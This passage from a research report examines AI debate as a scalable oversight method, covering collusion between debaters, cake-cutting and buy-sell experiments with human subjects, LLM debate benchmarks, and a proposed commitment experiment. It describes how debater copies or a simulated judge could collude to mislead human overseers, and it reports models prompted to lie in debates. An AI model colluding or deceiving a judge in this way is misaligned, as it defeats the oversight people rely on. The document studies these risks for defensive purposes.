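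This argument holds only if the debaters care about nothing but their scores. If both also want the judge to believe the false answer, and Bob values that more than the point he gives up, both gain from the deal. A designer can also create a common interest by accident. For example, if both debaters earn a bonus for keeping the debate short, they may both gain by agreeing early.

Bob's incentive to break a deal with Alice also depends on how much he can win by being honest. In Li and colleagues' protocol with a ρ of 4 and three levels, his guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one run may be only 1 in 64. He could therefore give up as little as a 1.6% chance of winning by helping Alice, so even a slight preference for misleading the judge might be enough to make him collude.

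When one model plays both sides of a debate, its copies may collude without making a deal. If the model cares about their combined score, the payoffs give it no reason to tell the truth, because that score is always zero. The copies can also share a habit of leaving certain claims unchallenged, without communicating. Opposed payoffs would reward the first copy that challenged such a claim, but training can reinforce the challenge only after a copy has tried it.

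The safety case sketch warns that a model standing in for the human judge might misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Since a judge doesn't have to be superhuman, the sketch suggests testing whether the simulated judge is capable of such deception. Opposed payoffs between the debaters don't prevent this, because Alice and the judge can mislead people even if Bob argues honestly.

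A designer can remove the risk of collusion between debaters by using a protocol that protects the judge without relying on a second debater. The single-system protocols by Chen and colleagues protect the checker from false answers, some even when the system has unlimited computing power and others only when it is limited to polynomial time. Li and colleagues' protocol can offer similar protection if a program that the designer controls makes Bob's random picks. In prover–estimator debate, a simple program can't play Bob, because Bob has to judge how likely each claim is to be true.

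## What happens when people and models play these games

A safe strategy protects only the players who follow it, and the theorems about debate apply only to debaters who play well. In laboratory experiments, many people misreport their preferences even when doing so leaves them worse off. Experiments with AI models have mostly used untrained debaters arguing before a judge, so they measure how much the arguments help that judge and provide only indirect evidence about the theorems.

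### People cutting cakes

In *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice*, Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi (2018) paid volunteers, mostly students, to divide a "cake" shown as a line on a computer screen. Each subject valued certain stretches of the line, and the whole cake was worth 120 points. The instructions suggested an honest cut but added that another cut might earn more or less. In the first experiment, 133 people at the University of Essex played against programs that always followed this advice, without being told that their opponents were programs. In the second, 114 people in Mannheim and Heidelberg played against each other. Subjects divided each cake seven times and saw their opponents' tastes only in the last two rounds.

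Subjects misreported at least 40% of the time in every procedure and up to 85% in some, and they misreported more often in later rounds. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure in which honest cuts were consistently more common.

The table shows average points in the first experiment and the share of games that ended in envy in both experiments. In the first experiment, the subject always made the first cut when the players took turns.

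| Procedure | Players | Honest | Misreporting | Envy, against programs | Envy, against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut and choose | 2 | 60 | 86 | 7% | 4% |
| Last diminisher | 3 | 40 | 42 | 49% | 19% |
| Dubins–Spanier | 3 | 40 | 52 | 64% | 24% |
| Selfridge–Conway | 3 | 40 | 49 | 29% | 16% |
| Last diminisher | 4 | 30 | 45 | 55% | – |
| Dubins–Spanier | 4 | 30 | 19 | 77% | – |
| Even–Paz | 4 | 32 | 22 | 93% | – |

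Against programs, honest subjects got their guaranteed share and hardly anything more. Subjects who misreported did well in cut and choose but badly in two of the four-player procedures. Their gains were probably larger than lying would bring elsewhere, because Kyropoulou and colleagues chose valuations that rewarded a well-aimed lie, and the programs never lied. Against people, honest subjects averaged more than the others in five of the six procedures. But one of those five is cut and choose, where the honest group includes all the choosers, who had no reason to lie.

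Some subjects also lost their guarantee of a fair share by misreporting. Against programs, 19% of misreports in two-player games left the subject with less than a fair share, as did 32% in three-player games and 56% in four-player games.

With real players, Selfridge–Conway left some envy, but less on average than the other two three-player procedures. The difference was 28 percentage points when subjects played against programs but only 5 when they played against people, and the 5-point difference is no longer statistically significant after allowing for similarities between subjects in the same session. By the seventh round against people, last diminisher left less envy than Selfridge–Conway (9% compared with 12%). Kyropoulou and colleagues prove that a player in Selfridge–Conway can sometimes get a larger share by lying and end up envying someone as a result, so envy isn't always a sign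 that a player did badly.

Their most surprising result was that, in the simplest procedure, most cutters made a cut that the chooser's earlier choice had already shown to be worse for them. Suppose Dora cuts at 0.4 and Felix takes the right-hand piece. If she cuts at 0.3 the next time, he will take the right-hand piece again and she will get less than before. About 76% of cutters facing programs and 70% of those facing people made at least one mistake of this kind, and many made several. Cutters facing programs still improved, from an average of 68 points in the first round to 82 in the fifth. Their average reached 89 in the seventh round, when the screen showed the chooser's tastes.

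Kyropoulou and colleagues also cite earlier experiments, including some on matching markets, in which people misreported even though honesty was a dominant strategy. A proof that honesty is the best strategy therefore doesn't guarantee that players will be honest.

### Naming a price for half a firm

*Shotguns and Deadlocks* (Landeo and Spier, 2013) tested the buy–sell clause on 62 students at the University of Alberta. In each of 16 rounds, two partners shared a firm that would be worth either 250 or 500 tokens to a sole owner. The lower value was three times as likely, and only one partner knew the actual value. The informed partner named the price in half of the sessions, and the uninformed partner in the other half. The partner naming the price chose from six options, including 125 and 250, which are half of the two possible values.

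| Who named the price | Value of the firm | Average price | Equal splits | Proposer's average | Chooser's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed partner | 250 | 144 | 60% | 113 | 137 |
| Informed partner | 500 | 214 | 40% | 242 | 258 |
| Uninformed partner | 250 | 137 | 82% | 113 | 137 |
| Uninformed partner | 500 | 140 | 7% | 139 | 361 |

Informed proposers named half the true value, as theory predicts, in 60% of rounds with a low-value firm and 40% with a high-value one. Uninformed proposers were closer to the theory, naming the predicted 125 in 81% of rounds. Choosers did better than proposers in every row, because any price other than half the firm's value gives the chooser a chance to take the better side.

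Landeo and Spier advise that the informed partner should propose, and they stress that this raises equal splits from 7% to 40% when the firm is valuable. Across both kinds of firm, however, equal splits were slightly more common with an uninformed proposer (63% against 55%), because 125 is the right price for most firms. The better argument for their rule is that it narrows the payoff gap between the partners. On average, the chooser got 22 tokens more than an informed proposer and about 75 more than an uninformed one.

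The students who chose whether to buy or sell bought 90% of the time when the price was 125 and sold 97% of the time when it was 250, which made an honest price more profitable for the proposer. Choosers who flipped coins would have removed that incentive. Given the students' choices, a proposer who knows that the firm is worth 500 gets 250 by naming 250 but only about 150 on average by naming 125. If the firm is worth 250, the honest price of 125 earns 125, while a price of 250 earns about 8 on average. Many proposers still failed to take advantage of this.

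When each partner has a private value for the firm, theory predicts that proposers will move away from their safe price. Kittsteiner, Ockenfels and Trhal (2012), in *Partnership dissolution mechanisms in the laboratory*, found that many subjects instead bid their valuations, especially under the buy–sell clause. As a result, the clause did slightly better than an auction at giving the firm to the partner who valued it more.

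Oechssler and Roomets (2023), in *Dissolving an ambiguous partnership*, found the opposite ranking with a harder problem. Their 220 subjects in Heidelberg each shared an asset with a partner. It would pay €20 or nothing, depending on the colour of a marble drawn from a bag whose mix of colours nobody knew. Each subject tried a buy–sell clause, an auction and five minutes of free bargaining by chat, with a different partner each time. The asset went to the partner who valued it more in 64% of auctions and 61% of buy–sell games, compared with at least 50% if it had been assigned by coin toss. The figure for free bargaining was only 45%, largely because 32% of pairs never agreed and lost the asset.

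In the buy–sell games, choosers made the more serious mistakes. A chooser can't influence the price, so the best plan is to buy when the price is below half of their own value for the asset and sell when it is above. The price at which they switch from buying to selling should therefore rise by 50 cents for each extra euro of value, but it rose by only about 7 cents. Oechssler and Roomets estimated each subject's value from a separate question, and errors in those estimates would make the relationship look weaker than it was. Even so, the average switching point was €5.06, while half the average value was about €3.87, so many choosers were prepared to overpay. In theory, proposers cause the clause's inefficiency, but they named €3.76 on average, close to half of the average value.

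All of these subjects had to use the clause. In *Trigger happy or gun shy?*, Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010) studied partners with unequal information who could choose what kind of offer to make. Theory predicted that they would avoid naming a buy–sell price and instead make plain offers to buy or to sell, and the laboratory data supported this prediction. In *Calling the Price or Making the Call?*, Bauch and Müller (2026) give the related explanation that real partners rarely invoke these clauses because an owner may do better as the chooser and so wait for the other to start.

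### Debaters who defend the answer they believe

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment with AI debaters that comes closest to including a choosing step. The debates covered 128 questions from each of nine sets. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. For comparison, the judges also answered alone and in consultancy, where a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it.

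With assigned sides, debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy. Consultancy is a weak baseline, since half of the consultants argued for the wrong answer and nobody contradicted them. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone. On mathematics, science and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the benefit was small or absent. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself on those questions, debate made it less accurate.

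In the chosen-side version, one debater defends the answer it believes and the other must argue the opposite side. The believed answer was right for 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text-only questions without an article and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who heard only a consultant tended to accept its chosen answer, right or wrong. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often but also rejected some right ones. Whether adding an opponent helps overall depends on how often the model is wrong, which an overseer doesn't know.

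Kenton and colleagues asked the model each question directly, then went back to debates they had already run and picked out the debater whose assigned side matched the model's answer. This differs from the choice in cut and choose, because no debater looked at the terms and took the side more likely to win. The study therefore tests how judges respond to sincere claims, but not whether a debater can pick the favoured side of a handicapped contest.

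The study by Kenton and colleagues does support one assumption behind such a handicap, that the right answer is easier to defend. All five debater set-ups they rated were more persuasive when defending the truth. Part of this advantage may come from the models' honesty training, which may have made them poor liars. On questions without an article, the advantage did not clearly grow as debaters became more persuasive.

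Cutting the debate from three rounds to one did not significantly change accuracy. In a protocol that splits claims, later rounds narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. These debaters had no rules for splitting claims, so the result is weak evidence against longer debates that have them.

### Scoring the reward for truth

Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a protocol. Suppose the judge believes whatever the AI says. If the AI happens to be honest, the verdicts will be excellent, but the protocol does nothing to keep it honest. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, therefore compare what an AI earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one:

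> agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an AI argue for that answer. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities needn't add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations. A judge who always believes the AI produces a score of zero, however accurate the verdicts are.

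The measure is similar to the guarantees in the debate theorems, since completeness and soundness also compare how an honest and a dishonest debater fare. The following figures are this report's own calculation, which applies the measure to the protocol by Li and colleagues, with Alice's chance of winning in place of the judge's probability. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a liar can win up to 63 of every 64 runs, so a single run guarantees a score of only 0.016. If one loss in 300 runs is enough to reject Alice, the guaranteed score is 4.7. The benchmark's software accepts new protocols, so a researcher could measure how far real models fall short of these figures.

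Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested debate and other protocols on 100 school mathematics problems, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge and giving some of the debaters a calculator. Debate rewarded truth more than any other protocol. Consultancy did worse than a judge who ignored the AI, apparently because the conversation gave the consultant more chances to mislead. Neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking had a significant effect.

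The models lied because they were prompted to, so the scores measure how much better honest arguments do than prompted lies. A model that had learned to lie for reward might lie more skilfully.

### Debate against cooperation

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result for debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave two pairs of models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. They kept the 620 questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and one of them was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were much weaker models.

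In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the alternative, disagreement resolution, the models looked for the specific point that caused their disagreement and could switch sides.

| How the judge reached an answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After two separate presentations | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

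One of the two proposed answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Debate did no better, and it did worse than letting each model present its case without replying to the other. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of test, judge and model pair. But always siding with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, more than any of the protocols.

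The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases, so the higher score doesn't mean that the judges became better at telling truth from error. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are cooperating honestly and warn that a pair may agree on a falsehood. Their protocol drops the opposed payoffs that make collusion hard to sustain. Its advantage also disappeared with judges stronger than the weakest they tried, and debate scored about three points higher.

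The study suggests that a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right. At each turn, the models reported high, medium or low confidence, which Jiang and colleagues converted to probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 and scored by squared error. GLM-4.6's errors averaged between 0.068 and 0.075 when it settled on the right answer and between 0.536 and 0.549 when it settled on the wrong one. Constant high confidence would give 0.0625 and 0.5625, so GLM-4.6 must have reported high confidence more than 90% of the time in both cases. Overconfidence carried no penalty because nothing depended on these reports, whereas a binding bet is supposed to penalize it.

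The debaters in all three studies were models that hadn't been trained to debate, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. Poor accuracy in such debates shows that asking two capable models to argue is no substitute for the rules and training that the theorems assume. It doesn't refute the theorems, which are about good play, just as people's bad cuts don't refute the guarantee of a fair share.

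### A small test of a commitment

None of these three studies required debaters to commit to a probability, limited how fragile an argument could be, or handicapped one side. The 2018 pixel game came closer, because the liar sometimes had to name a digit in advance. Barnes and Christiano also asked human debaters for probabilities. This report proposes the design below for testing a commitment with current models at little cost. It uses one level of the protocol by Li and colleagues, because a program can then play Bob and nobody has to train two debaters against each other.

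Each question asks whether most of nine statements are true. The statements could be short calculations that the judge can check one at a time, but the judge may check only one per game. Alice is a language model that always has to argue for yes. In half of the questions seven statements are true, so she is right, and in the other half only four are, so she is wrong. The experimenter has the answer key and compares two rules:

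- **Binding:** Alice marks at least seven statements as true. A program then picks one of those at random, and she wins if the judge also finds it true.
- **Not binding:** Alice says only that at least seven statements are true. The program picks any of the nine, she says whether that one is true, and she wins if the judge agrees.

Seven is the smallest number of marks that keeps the argument's fragility below a limit of 2.5. A lying Alice who has to mark seven statements must include at least three false ones, so the program picks a false one at least 43% of the time. Under the second rule she can answer truthfully whichever statement comes up. If the judge is right about 95% of statements and Alice plays perfectly, she should win this often:

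| | Alice is right | Alice is wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | 95% | 56% | 39 points |
| **Not binding** | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The experimenter could measure the effect of the commitment to within about 12 points by running 400 short games, with 100 questions of each kind under each rule.

When the model is wrong, it may lose more often than the table predicts. The experimenter can then use the answer key to write the best possible false list, with four true statements and three false ones, and rerun those games so that the result doesn't depend on how well an untrained model lies. How often an honest Alice wins is harder to predict. If she wrongly marks one of her seven statements, she will lose about one game in seven even with a perfect judge. Replacing the calculations with claims about research papers would make her task more realistic and begin to measure how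 often a true conclusion has a sturdy argument that a model can find.

A test of binding probabilities needs more setup, because a program with the answer key can't play Alice. Against such a program, Bob's best number would not be his honest one. Suppose he is 70% sure that a statement is true. If he says 0.7, an Alice who knows the truth bets correctly every time, and he loses 0.42 points on average. If he says 1, he loses only 0.3 on average. Alice has to share Bob's uncertainty, so she should be a second copy of the same model, and both copies need training before their bets can show whether the commitment works.
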